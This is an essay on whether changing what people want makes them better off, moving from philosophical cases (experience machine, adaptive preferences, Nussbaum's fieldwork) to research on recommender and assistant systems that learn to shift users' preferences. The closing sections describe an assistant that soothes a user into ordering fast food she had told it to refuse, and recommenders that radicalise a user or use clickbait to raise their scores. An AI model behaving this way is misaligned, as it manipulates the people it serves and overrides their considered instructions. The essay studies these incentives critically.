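Gertrude's new desires don't make her feel anything, so perhaps we should count felt satisfaction instead. Robert Nozick's experience machine, which can give people any experiences they like, tests this idea. Someone who wants to write a great novel can plug in and have the experience of writing one without writing anything. If only experiences matter to how well a life goes, this person should plug in. Nozick thought we would refuse, because we want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them.

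His machine leaves people's wants unchanged and makes them believe those wants are met, as the false letter did to Parfit. A refusal to plug in therefore counts against measuring well-being by felt satisfaction, but it has no bearing on someone whose wants have changed and who actually gets what they now want.

People's refusal to enter the experience machine may also be weaker evidence than it once seemed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a revisionist trend that has reduced confidence in the argument. Felipe De Brigard reversed the case by asking people to imagine that they had always lived in a machine and could now leave. People who care most about reality should want to leave. De Brigard concluded from the answers that people tend to prefer the life they already have. Critics objected that his subjects were all students, and that differences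 in how the scenarios treated personal relationships may have exaggerated the effect. Dan Weijers tried to remove the preference for the familiar with a scenario in which the person has already spent half their time in the machine and half outside it. Intuitions about this scenario conflicted.

These results weaken Nozick's argument, but they give little support to the view that felt satisfaction is what makes a person better off. Someone who would rather keep their present life than move to a more enjoyable one seems to care about something besides enjoyment, unless the preference is a mistake.

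### The preference adjustment machine

Zinke imagines a different machine, which changes the wants and leaves the world as it is. It deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and creates the strongest possible preferences for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the user strongly wants it to be even. Once everyone has plugged in, they all want the world to be as it is, and preference satisfaction is at its maximum. A utilitarian who cares only about the amount of satisfaction would have to conclude that we are obliged to plug in ourselves and everyone else.

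Zinke says that her intuition is the same if the machine, instead of adding silly preferences about fish and dinosaurs, can only change the content of preferences people already have. A doctor who wanted to cure malaria would then want malaria to be exactly as common as it is, and so would her patients.

Some people prefer not to plug in. Zinke, for example, says she has a very strong preference that no neuroscientist change her preference not to commit suicide today. But the machine could first remove most such preferences. If someone had a preference against its own removal as well, the machine could always outweigh it by creating enough strong preferences.

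She therefore thinks preference utilitarianism needs something like the rule of satisfying existing wants first, which she calls a Preference Principle. Her version gives priority only to "intrinsic and ideal" preferences, which are for things we want for their own sake and would still want after reflection.

This rule would keep the doctor's wish to cure malaria if a cure is possible. But its results depend on what counts as impossible. A cure may be possible at a price that nobody will pay, and a system that controls what is available can make a want impossible to satisfy and then remove it. The rule also seems wrong about some wants that really are impossible to satisfy. A widow may go on wishing that her husband were alive. The rule would require removing that wish, though she may think that losing it would make her a worse person and no happier in any way she cares about.

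Zinke doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify the rule. One could reply that changing people's minds is difficult and often goes wrong, and that people would trust each other less if they thought it might happen to them. These are good reasons to follow the rule at present, but they become weaker as the methods improve, and they don't explain what would be wrong with a machine that did this perfectly.

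### A brand-new life

Heathwood describes a more tempting offer, in which a billionaire will move you to a new city, with new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you now. You can never go back or see your family again, but a "complacency pill" will gradually make you want your new life and stop missing the old one. Your present life is good but has some disappointments, and the new one would satisfy far more of the desires you would have while living it.

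Whether the new life is better for you depends on which desires we use to judge it. On Same-World theories, a term Heathwood takes from Eden Lin, we judge each life by the desires you would have in it, so the new life is better. On Actual-World theories, we judge both lives by the desires you actually have, so your old life is better as long as you stay in it. But if you take the pill, the new desires become your actual ones, and the new life is better. On Actual-World theories, then, whichever life you choose is the better one, and Heathwood and Parfit both consider this a serious defect.

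We could avoid the contradiction by always using the desires you had before the offer. But Heathwood has another example that makes trouble for this. Suppose he has no desire to try an unfamiliar cuisine, but would love it if he did. Judged by his present desire for his usual food, trying it would be a mistake. One answer is that he presumably also wants to enjoy his meals, and the new cuisine serves this wish better than the old one does. His original desires can then count in favour of acquiring a new taste. They count much less clearly in favour of the billionaire's offer, which would take away his friends, family and career, and give him little that he already wanted. (Whether a person's earlier preferences should have authority over later ones is a further question, which matters most for consent.)

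Heathwood accepts that the new life would be better for him, but says he wouldn't choose it and that refusing it does not seem irrational. He leaves open why. Part of the reason is surely that other people would lose him, but many of us would still refuse if they were given pills too.

If you learned, as in De Brigard's reversal of the experience machine, that you had taken such a pill ten years ago, you would probably want to stay as you are. This shows less than it does with the experience machine, because a pill that works would make you want to stay whether or not it had done you any good.

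### Rawls and the bare person

Rawls, in *Social unity and primary goods*, published in 1982, argues that theories of this kind misdescribe what it is to be a person. His direct target is a version of utilitarianism, set out by the economist Kenneth Arrow, that ranks people's levels of well-being without measuring the distances between them. It writes a person's well-being as

w = u(x, y)

Here x stands for the person's circumstances, such as goods, rights and opportunities, and y stands for features of the person, including abilities, desires and final ends. Everyone in the society accepts the same function u, so they agree about which combinations of person and circumstances are better. Since w depends on both x and y, Ann can raise it by getting a better house or by becoming someone who is better satisfied with the house she has.

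Rawls concludes that people who thought about themselves in this way would not be really committed to any aims. They would treat their desires and characters as things to adjust to rise in the ranking. He calls them "bare persons" and thinks their psychology makes sense only if they ultimately seek an agreeable feeling. Arrow was also uneasy about this, and wrote that reducing people to a list of qualities denies their individuality. Rawls believes that classical utilitarianism contrasts with his own view in much the same way.

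The objection applies even when the new satisfactions are not shallow. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an online essay, adapts a case by the philosopher Richard Arneson in which someone is attached to their spouse, friends and family, and loves philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would remove all these desires without side effects and leave only the desire to know more about the world. Knowledge is worth wanting, but it seems strange to give up an attachment to one's spouse for it.

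A utilitarian can reply that the theory is about how well people's lives go and doesn't require them to think of their attachments as replaceable. Ann can love her friends without asking whether other friends would satisfy her more. This is a fair reply about people, but it is less reassuring about optimising systems, because a system that maximised w for Ann would replace her friends whenever this raised the total, even if she never thought of them as replaceable.

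Rawls's own measure would remove the reason for doing this. In questions of justice he would compare people by an index of primary goods, such as rights, liberties and opportunities:

g = f(x, p)

The constant p replaces the variable y and represents only what all citizens have in common as free and equal people. Making Ann love the sea doesn't change g, so it wouldn't help a system maximise g. But g also stays the same if Ann is miserable by the sea. Rawls accepts this because he is asking what a just society owes its citizens, and people's ends may be too different to rank on a common scale. He imagines a society in which some people value the quiet contemplation of nature and others value risk and rivalry, and each group finds the other's way of life distasteful. But we can't use a measure that leaves out what people want to judge whether satisfying a new want is good for them.

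### Counting only frustration

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) defends antifrustrationism, the view that satisfying a want is good only because it prevents the want from being frustrated. On this view, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is as good as not having the preference. In Hemmerich's first approximation of the view, a person's score is minus the sum of the strengths of their unsatisfied desires, so the best possible score is zero.

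Antifrustrationism handles most of the cases so far well. On this view, Gertrude gains nothing from her new desires. Parfit's addict gains nothing from the fulfilled cravings and is worse off because the wish not to be addicted is unfulfilled. The second step of Zinke's machine, which creates new preferences, achieves nothing. The view also gives some protection to people who don't want to be changed, because no number of new satisfactions can make up for frustrating that desire.

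However, it does not rule out the first step of the machine, because if frustration is all that matters, deleting an unsatisfied preference is as good as satisfying it. Hemmerich gives the example of Beth, a prisoner who strongly desires to be free. She could try to escape through a secret tunnel and would probably succeed, but a fellow inmate offers her a pill that is certain to remove her desire for freedom permanently. Suppose that the desire has a strength of 10, that the tunnel works 95 per cent of the time, and that her other desires would be satisfied equally well inside and outside prison. Her expected score is −0.5 if she tries the tunnel and 0 if she takes the pill, so on this view she should take the pill.

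Beth may also want to remain someone who wants to be free. If this wish has a strength of 12, taking the pill gives her a score of −12 and she should use the tunnel. But a second pill could remove that wish first. (What people should do when there is no tunnel is a question about adaptation to deprivation.)

The view also implies that a person with very few desires may be doing as well as anyone can. Hemmerich describes Anna, who is depressed and has lost every desire except to lie in bed all day, which she does. Her score is zero, the highest possible. Anyone with even one unsatisfied desire scores below zero, and Fehige accepts that such a life is not worth living. Peter Singer, who once tentatively held a similar view, suggested adding a baseline so that lives with only moderate frustration score above zero. The baseline looks ad hoc, as he conceded, and Anna would still have the highest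 possible score.

### One replacement, seven verdicts

Suppose Ann wants to play the piano, with a strength of 6, but has no piano. Someone could buy her one, remove the want, or replace it with a want of strength 9 for her kitchen to be green, which it already is. Suppose also that she has no other relevant wants, and that whatever happens she would rather have a life with music in it.

| How to judge | Leave her alone | Buy a piano | Remove the want | Replace the want |
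|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up met wants | 0 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Met wants minus unmet wants | −6 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Share of wants that are met | 0 | 1 | undefined | 1 |
| Antifrustrationism | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Her preferences about her whole life | no gain | gain | no gain | no gain |
| Her original preferences | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| An objective list of goods | no gain | gain | no gain | no gain |

The first four ways of judging come from Hemmerich's classification. Replacing her want for a piano with one for a green kitchen is better than buying the piano only on the two that value each new satisfied want in proportion to its strength. The two options are equally good on the share of wants met and on antifrustrationism, so a system would choose the cheaper one, usually replacing the want. The last three ways of judging all favour buying the piano, but her whole-life preferences do so only while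 she wants a life with music.

Judging whether she is better off by her original preferences avoids this weakness, because nothing that happens to her afterwards can change what they were. But this approach has the opposite fault, because it gives no weight to a taste she had no reason to want until she acquired it.

An objective list avoids both problems. Parfit describes it as a theory on which certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. The good things might include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being aware of true beauty, and the bad ones might include being deceived or manipulated. Such a list would favour playing the piano over having a green kitchen, because playing develops an ability. If someone tricked Ann into her new preference, the trick would make her life worse. The strengths of her preferences, 6 and 9, don't matter. But if the replacement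 were a love of the poetry already on her shelves, the list might favour it over the piano. The list could also favour giving Ann poetry she doesn't love, though it is hard to see what good the poems would do her if they bored her.

Parfit ends his appendix with a composite view that avoids this last difficulty. Perhaps what is good for people is having things like knowledge, love and beauty while strongly wanting them, and either the having or the wanting alone has little or no value. On this view, a new want that is already met can benefit someone if its object was worth having. Ann is better off for learning to love the birds in her garden, but not for wanting her kitchen to be the colour it is. Anna would be better off if she came to want the company of the friends who already visit her. The view is less helpful about Arneson's pill, because Sam and knowledge are both worth wanting, and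 someone who exchanged one for the other would have a good they strongly wanted either way.

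## When is adapting to one's circumstances reasonable, and when does it hide an injustice?

People also come to want what they have without any machine or pill. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, a social theorist, uses the fox in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to raise a problem for utilitarians. If the fox doesn't want the grapes, keeping them from him seems to do him no harm. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his indifference can hardly justify keeping them from him.

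Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person forms or changes it in response to what is available. Nearly every adult has many such preferences, and most seem harmless.

### Behind the fox's back

Elster thinks it matters how the change comes about. In a version of his argument in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he contrasts the fox with someone who plans his own character, such as a Stoic or a Buddhist. Frustration changes what the fox wants through a causal process he isn't aware of. The Stoic or Buddhist notices that he is frustrated, understands why, and sets out to want something else. Both may end up wanting only what they can get, but Elster regards the fox's new preference as suspect because, unlike the Stoic's, it isn't autonomous.

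Since we can rarely watch a preference forming, Elster suggests some signs to look for. Adaptation usually makes people think less of the options they can't have, whereas character planning makes them appreciate the available ones more. A man in a disappointing marriage might dwell on the faults of the women who rejected him, or learn to appreciate the one who accepted him. Adaptation also tends to go further than it needs to and to reverse when circumstances change back, unlike a preference learned from experience.

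Elster also proposes a more formal condition. If a person prefers *x* to *y*, a change in the available options may leave her indifferent between them, but it should not make her prefer *y* to *x*. Suppose a free man would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once inside, he comes to prefer being a guard even to being free. Losing his freedom might be a reason to stop longing for it, but not to rank being a guard above it.

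Elster admits that he can't define autonomy, which makes it hard to say what is wrong with the fox. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, suggests that the trouble lies in influences that can explain a preference only if they stay hidden. If the fox realised that he calls the grapes sour only because he can't reach them, he could no longer explain his dislike by their sourness. His unawareness of the process can't be the whole problem, because we don't consciously decide to be hungry or sleepy either. But a sleepy person can know why she wants to go to bed and still want to, just as a Stoic can know why he gave up wanting to be rich and still not want it.

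Bovens (1992) argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes does not. Suppose a woman fails to get a job with interesting work and short hours, and decides it wasn't worth having. If she still thinks interesting work and short hours make a job good, this is sour grapes, because her view of this job no longer fits her view of jobs in general. If she has come to care more about living near her friends, it is character planning, because she can judge every job by the new standard. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) develops this idea with the example of a commuter who can't buy the more fuel-efficient of two cars. That is a good reason to buy the other car, but not to care less about fuel, because the commute is just as long.

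Coherence is a useful test when someone has changed her mind about one job, but less so when she has adapted thoroughly. A woman who thinks that no woman, including herself, should have a well-paid job may have perfectly coherent preferences.

### Wanting little

This kind of case most worries the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. In their introduction to the 1982 collection, Sen and Williams write that someone under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage or the experience to desire freedom. They conclude that something can be valuable even if nobody desires it.

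In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes several women in India. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage and seems to have thought abuse was painful but part of a woman's lot. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln where women earned less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion, and she didn't protest. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met women who had been severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but apparently felt no anger about it and didn't think of themselves as malnourished.

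A government programme then taught the women in the desert to expect more, and they began to ask the local authorities for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum reports that their discontent went "way up", so a satisfaction survey might well have made the programme look like a failure. Elster cites a similar finding that American soldiers were more frustrated with the promotion system in the services where promotion was more likely.

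Elster's main example is the Industrial Revolution. Suppose people get 10 units of satisfaction from life before it, by the standards they have at the time. Afterwards they want more, and get only 7 from industrial life. By their new standards, going back would give them 2, and sharing the benefits of industry more widely would give them 9. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is Elster's. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction must say that they should never have industrialised, because 10 is more than 7. Elster thinks that a large gain in autonomy can outweigh such a loss, and that we don't want to solve social problems with "vast doses of tranquillisers". He may be too confident that the new wants are more autonomous, since employers and shopkeepers shape wants too. But the example does show that people can be less satisfied after an improvement they would refuse to reverse.

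Sen and Nussbaum would therefore judge how people fare by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. Nussbaum defends a list of central capabilities that every government should secure, while leaving people free not to use them. She also gives weight to what people want, and thinks it important that the women in Andhra Pradesh wouldn't choose to go back.

These women's preferences may not all have adapted. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, points out that Vasanti never came to prefer being abused. She hated it and put up with it, which he calls resignation. A system that observed only that she stayed would miss her hatred of the abuse, but one that asked her what she hated might detect it. The injustice would be harder to detect in the Rabindranath Tagore story that Nussbaum quotes, in which a wife says that neglect doesn't hurt women who think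 little of themselves, because it doesn't seem unjust to them. The malnourished women seem different again, since they partly lacked information. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) argues that such distinctions matter for deciding how to help. Vasanti already knew that abuse is bad, so she needed somewhere to go rather than information.

### The insult in calling a preference adaptive

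People can easily apply the idea of adaptive preferences too widely and dismiss whatever poor women say they want. Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about development, gives a narrower account. As *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* summarises it, a preference is a problem only if it both conflicts with objective values and arises from bad circumstances. A well-fed monk's preference for fasting wouldn't qualify, because deprivation didn't produce it. Nor would a poor woman's love of her garden, because a garden is worth loving. Khader also warns against assuming that oppressed women think little of themselves, since the way they compare themselves with their peers often shows a clear sense of their own worth.

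Even this account may insult people. A woman who says she doesn't want to be promoted may have thought about it for years, and now a visitor tells her that she only says so because of her circumstances. Terlazzo argues that Nussbaum's account, which relies on a view of what is good for people, shows them one kind of respect but denies them another, and that an acceptable account must show both.

The insult is worst when the visitor overrules her, and milder when the visitor only opens the promotion to women and lets her refuse it. Breakey argues that an adaptive preference can be a good reason to respect what a person wants done to herself, but is a poor basis for deciding what opportunities other people should have. If the woman at the kiln doesn't want to be promoted, nobody should promote her against her will. But her reluctance doesn't justify a rule that bars women from promotion, especially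 if the rule helped cause that reluctance.

### In defence of giving up

Sometimes we should want less. By Zinke's reasoning, a teenager who will never sing well enough to be a pop star should try to change her ambition herself, rather than just leaving it to her parents to interest her in painting.

Breakey draws on the Stoics and Epicureans to defend this kind of change. Wanting what we can't have brings disappointment and anxiety, and uses up time we could spend on something else. He distinguishes "I would be happier if I stopped wanting this" from "this isn't worth wanting". The daughter can believe that being a pop star would be wonderful and still stop wanting to be one. She makes the fox's mistake only if she decides, because she can't become a pop star, that pop stars must be miserable.

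Few people who want to be pop stars succeed, so poor odds alone can't show that she should give up. It also matters what she would sacrifice by trying, and whether she enjoys singing even if nobody pays to hear it. Her parents may also be wrong about her voice. Zinke also mentions introducing her to punk music, which would preserve much more of what she wanted than painting would.

Elster's preference for deliberate change seems too strict for unattainable wishes. Nussbaum observes that children may want to fly like birds, but that they drop the wish and are probably better off without it. She wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. People don't usually give up such ambitions through a Stoic programme of self-improvement, and they would be no more admirable if they did.

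Donald Bruckner, whose defence of adaptation Breakey discusses, asks whether a person would endorse an adapted preference if she examined it, which makes how she acquired it less important. Breakey imagines a woman whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. She now loves the game and would endorse her love of it. Forbidding her to play because her parents exploited her would harm her again.

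A person's endorsement of a desire is less reassuring when the circumstances that shaped the desire also shaped the standards she judges it by. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who doesn't want to wash the dishes, but who has learned to want to be obedient and disapproves of her reluctance. On reflection she would endorse the obedience, but Friedman plausibly thinks that the reluctance is more the wife's own.

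Almost everyone who lives long enough has to adapt to age or disability. Suppose Ann, who always preferred the mountains, is now 80 and can't climb them. She spends a summer by the sea, takes up painting boats, and comes to love it there. It would be odd to tell her that she doesn't really love it just because she can no longer climb.

People who have been disabled for years may say that their lives are good. Their experience makes them the best placed to know, but it also leads others to suspect that they have adapted. If we treat every favourable report as a sign of adaptation, nothing they say can count as evidence that their lives are good. A man who uses a wheelchair may no longer wish to walk, and may no longer expect to get into the town library, which has steps. Nobody needs to revive his wish to walk, but the town should build a ramp even if he has stopped asking for one.

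### Four tests and three people

These arguments suggest four tests for whether an adaptive preference is suspect. We can ask how it arose, whether the person would endorse it, whether what she wants is good for her, or whether she had other options. Elster uses a version of the last test when he says a want can't result from necessity if the person knows she is free to do otherwise.

Suppose the daughter drifts from singing to painting without noticing why, and Ann deliberately learns to love the sea. Suppose also that a kiln worker, barred from promotion because she is a woman, gradually stops wanting to be promoted. All three would endorse the change in what they want, because they see no point in wanting what they can't have.

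| Test | The daughter | Ann at 80 | The kiln worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | suspect | acceptable | suspect |
| Endorsement | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| Content | acceptable | acceptable | suspect |
| Loss of options | suspect | suspect | suspect |

The origin test classifies the daughter's change of ambition with the kiln worker's, although hers seems as harmless as Ann's. By the endorsement test, nothing is wrong with any of these changes. A loss of options shows only that adaptation may have occurred. Judging by content gives the most plausible results here, but it might give the wrong one if the kiln worker disliked supervising people and would have turned the job down anyway.

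It also helps to ask whether anyone owed her the options she lost. Nobody owes the daughter a career in pop music or Ann young knees, but the kiln's owner does owe women an equal chance of promotion. This would be true even if the worker had never wanted promotion, so her adaptation isn't what makes the rule unjust. The philosopher Dale Dorsey has argued that adaptive preferences are a red herring because some other consideration always explains what is wrong, and he seems to be right in this case. Adaptation still matters in practice because it removes the complaint that would have drawn attention to the rule.

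### When someone else produces the adaptation

Elster treats deliberate manipulation as a separate matter, since the fox's desires change without anyone's help. He quotes the political theorist Steven Lukes, who suggests that getting people to have the desires you want them to have may be the supreme exercise of power. Following the historian Paul Veyne, Elster doubts that rulers can do this on purpose. He thinks subjects learn to be content with little because they find frustration intolerable, and that their rulers benefit from this without causing it. That may be true of the ancient rulers Veyne studied, but it is less safe to assume about software that can test thousands of messages and keep the ones that work.

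Suppose the kiln's owner uses such a system to make women content without promotion. Nature took away Ann's mountains, and nobody could give them back, but the owner could simply change his rule. He has chosen to remove the want instead of the obstacle, and he profits from the choice. The women's contentment also stops being evidence that the rule suits them, because he would have produced it either way. (Whether he also manipulates them depends partly on what he conceals.)

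The government programme in Andhra Pradesh also changed what women wanted, so such a change isn't wrong merely because it comes from outside. Nussbaum also quotes a vegetable seller in Ahmedabad who makes videos. She says that when poor women see others like themselves working in health care, they become confident that they can learn to do it. Such videos make women want more, and the women can then find out for themselves whether clean water or a new skill is worth having, whereas the owner's system makes them less likely to find out what they are missing.

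### Contentment with a wrong

Suppose the owner's rule has cost one worker 100 a month for ten years, so he owes her 12,000. She is angry and wants the money. For 50, he can have the system change what she reads and hears until she no longer minds. If ending her complaint were all that mattered, he should pay the 50 instead of the 12,000.

She would stop complaining, but he would still owe her 12,000. If the effect wore off after a year and she wanted the money again, she would be right to ask for it, because he had owed it to her the whole time. Making her content also makes her less likely to collect the debt, so it looks more like a second wrong than a partial repayment.

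The worker could forgive the debt, but she would have to choose to do so, knowing what he owes her and being free to insist on it. Not minding is different because it is a state he put her in, not a choice she made. Even if she did forgive him, she could not do so on behalf of the other women he refused to promote.

One might reply that her anger was unpleasant and that she is better off without it. This is a serious point when nobody can right the wrong. Suppose now that Beth, the prisoner who could take a pill to remove her desire for freedom, was wrongly convicted, has lost every appeal, and has no tunnel to escape through. Longing for freedom only makes her miserable. If she wants relief, it would be cruel to refuse her so that her misery can remind other people of the injustice.

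But she could stop longing to leave and still believe that she is innocent and that the verdict was unjust, just as the daughter can stop wanting to be a pop star without thinking less of pop stars. The state would still owe her freedom, and if she died in prison, it would still owe her family an admission that she was innocent.

People can also easily mistake a fixable injustice for one that nobody can put right, particularly if they would have to pay to fix it. New evidence might clear Beth in five years, but because her original pill was permanent, she might then have no wish to leave. A pill that wore off when she was released would be much better for her, because she would want her freedom again when she could have it. Elster treats reversibility as a mark of the fox's kind of adaptation, but for Beth it would be an advantage.

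## Why would a system that maximises satisfaction change what people want?

The kiln's owner set out to make women content without promotion, but a system can have a similar effect even if nobody who built it wanted that. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the general argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). If a system's score depends on how well things suit people's later preferences, it can raise the score by giving them more of what they want or by making what they want easier to supply. In Russell's example, a program that chooses posts to get as many clicks as possible can do better by making its users more predictable, because it can then predict what they will click on. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about any recommender trained to achieve long-term results.

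A system can learn to change what people want without anyone intending to deceive them. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) describes an online shop whose recommender learns to shift customers' preferences so that they buy more, at their own expense, although the shop never meant it to. Such a system learns by trial and error. Suppose a music service happens to play some users more and more similar songs, and a month later they skip fewer of them. Fewer skips raise the service's score, so training will make it choose such sequences more often, even if it has no representation of taste or of changing it. The system might also come to mislead people, but only if that happened to raise the score.

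Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Its makers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. In training, soothing her worries about her health worked better than continually encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes her and orders the fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

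### A model in which preferences can change

Designers of such systems usually rely on a model called a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, and the action changes the state with certain probabilities. A reward function scores each step, and the system looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected total score. The model assumes that the reward function never changes, which is reasonable for a game of chess but not for Alice, because what she wants can change.

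Carroll and colleagues therefore add the person's outlook to the model. Her outlook can change from step to step, the system's actions can affect it, and she may value the same event differently after it changes. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, and write it as

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Here S is the set of possible states of the world, A is the set of actions, and Θ is the set of outlooks the person could have. T gives the probability of each next state and outlook, given the current state, outlook and action. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the value that a person with outlook θ puts on the system taking action *a* in state *s* and bringing about state *s′*.

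An outlook includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because the methods that infer what people want can't reliably tell them apart. Such a method might conclude from a bad chess player's moves that she is trying to lose. So telling Ann truthfully that her banana is ripe counts as changing her reward function, just as hypnotising her would.

Whether a system has influenced someone depends on how she would have developed if it had done nothing, which is called the inaction baseline. In the model, a policy influences her if it makes any sequence of outlooks more or less likely than inaction would. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it influences her. This definition is broad enough to include cases where changing people does nothing for the score. For example, if a designer rewarded a system only for acting at random, and random actions happened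 to change people, there would be an influence incentive. It can also be unclear what doing nothing would be, since a recommender has to recommend something. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests that for educational software the right comparison may be with a human tutor.

The model doesn't settle which of a person's outlooks should provide the score. It may seem that we could avoid the question by treating her tastes as one more part of the world, like the weather, and then maximising reward in the usual way. But the most natural way of doing this already gives an answer, which is to score each moment by the outlook she has at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time objective:

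U_RT = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The sum runs over all the steps, and θₜ is her outlook at step *t*. Judging each step by her outlook at the time seems sensible because she is the one living through it. Recommenders that maximise clicks over a long period do roughly this, since each click reflects the user's outlook when she clicks.

The final objective scores every step by the last outlook she has, θ_H, where H is the number of steps:

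U_F = Σ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Its appeal is that people often judge better in hindsight. Developers do something similar when they train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, because the raters judge an answer after it has had its effect on them. (Carroll and colleagues also consider six other objectives, most of which try to avoid the trouble that these two cause.)

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

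Their main example is a man called Bob. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. The original Bob values seeing this material at −100, but Bob the conspiracy theorist values it at 100. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to the original Bob.

Under the real-time objective, the first exposure scores −100 because the original Bob experiences it. Each later exposure scores 100, so the total over H steps is −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100(H − 2). Under the final objective, the conspiracy theorist's preferences determine the score for every step, including the first.

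| Number of steps | Do nothing | Influence Bob, real-time | Influence Bob, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| 30 | 0 | 2,800 | 3,000 |

Over two steps, influencing Bob and leaving him alone score equally on the real-time objective. There is no influence incentive yet, because a system could maximise its score without influencing him. Over any longer horizon, it can maximise its score only by making him a conspiracy theorist. On the final objective, this is true even over a single step, because the original Bob's objection doesn't count towards the total.

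No policy is best by the standards of both the original Bob and Bob the conspiracy theorist. The original Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, while Bob the conspiracy theorist wants the system always to show it, even if he were to lose interest.

A defender of the real-time objective might say that Bob gets 29 enjoyable days for one bad one, and that if becoming a conspiracy theorist were so terrible, he should have rated the first exposure lower than −100. To stop the system over 30 steps, he would have to rate it below −2,900. But if the original Bob may adjust his rating to get the result he wants, the conspiracy theorist should be allowed to do the same, and each could keep making his rating more extreme to override the other's.

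Carroll and colleagues also tell a more attractive story with the same mathematical structure. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and doesn't want her AI trainer to urge her to exercise. If it urges her anyway, she becomes energetic and wants it to keep urging her, even on days when she is tired. Many people would find this acceptable, or at least much better than what happens to Bob. An influence incentive means that the system will change the person whether or not this is good for her, so it is not an objection in itself.

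### Longer horizons

In Bob's example, the system takes a one-time loss and then gains at every later step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases like this, in which the person has an old outlook and a possible new one, nothing happens by chance, and the change is permanent. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward per step with the new outlook than with the old, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximises the real-time objective changes the person.

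The size of the initial cost affects only how long the horizon has to be. If a change costs 1,000 and then earns an extra 1 a day, it pays for itself after 1,000 days. The proof relies on the fact that when we average the score over more and more steps, the contribution of the first few shrinks toward zero. (Bob's case falls just outside this class, because he recovers as soon as the system does nothing, but the reasoning is similar.)

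Designers often give later rewards less weight, which might seem to prevent this. Suppose each step counts for a fraction γ of the one before. Influencing Bob forever is then worth

−100 + 100γ / (1 − γ)

This is positive whenever γ is above one half, so the system would have a reason to leave Bob alone only if tomorrow counted at most half as much as today.

The theorem doesn't imply that real people would be easier to satisfy if they had some other outlook, or that a system could give them that outlook. If a change would make someone harder to please, the system has an incentive to avoid it. A system that maximised contentment would have had a reason not to start the government programme in Andhra Pradesh, because the programme made the women there less content.

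The benefits of a change may also fade. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing earns 1 a step, while influence earns −10 on each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each time. Influence beats inaction over horizons of 6 to 15 steps but does worse over shorter or longer ones, so a designer who wanted to avoid influence could either shorten the horizon or lengthen it. A game might follow this pattern if it takes effort to learn, absorbs people for a while and then bores them.

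### Shorter horizons

Shortening the planning horizon is the more obvious remedy. A system that plans only one step ahead gains nothing from what Bob will enjoy tomorrow, so it doesn't influence him under the real-time objective. It also can't try out a form of influence in training if that influence takes twenty steps to work.

But some influence brings an immediate gain. Suppose an honest news story is worth 5 to a reader who trusts a website, and a clickbait headline is worth 8. After the clickbait, she no longer trusts the site, and anything it recommends is worth only 2 to her. (The numbers are invented, but Carroll and colleagues use an example of this kind.) A system that looks one step ahead shows her the clickbait, because 8 is more than 5. Over ten steps this yields at most 8 + 9 × 2 = 26, whereas honest stories would yield 50. A system with a longer horizon can take the loss of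 her trust into account, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

The ten-step system also uses clickbait if its task ends after the tenth step. Its best plan is then nine honest stories followed by one piece of clickbait, for a total of 53, because her disillusionment afterwards no longer counts. If it planned ten steps ahead again each day, it would keep to honest stories. But lengthening the horizon can also replace one kind of influence with another, because a system that plans that far ahead might discover forms of influence that a one-step system could never find, such as gradually getting her addicted to the site.

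It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimises. A video recommender may choose only the next video, but choose it by predicting how long the user will keep watching over the whole session. Suppose engineers repeatedly retrain it on the results of its own choices. Carroll and colleagues show that, if its predictions are accurate enough, it will end up with the policy that maximises watch time over the whole session, even though it never plans beyond the next video. They add that such accurate predictions are probably hard to get in practice.

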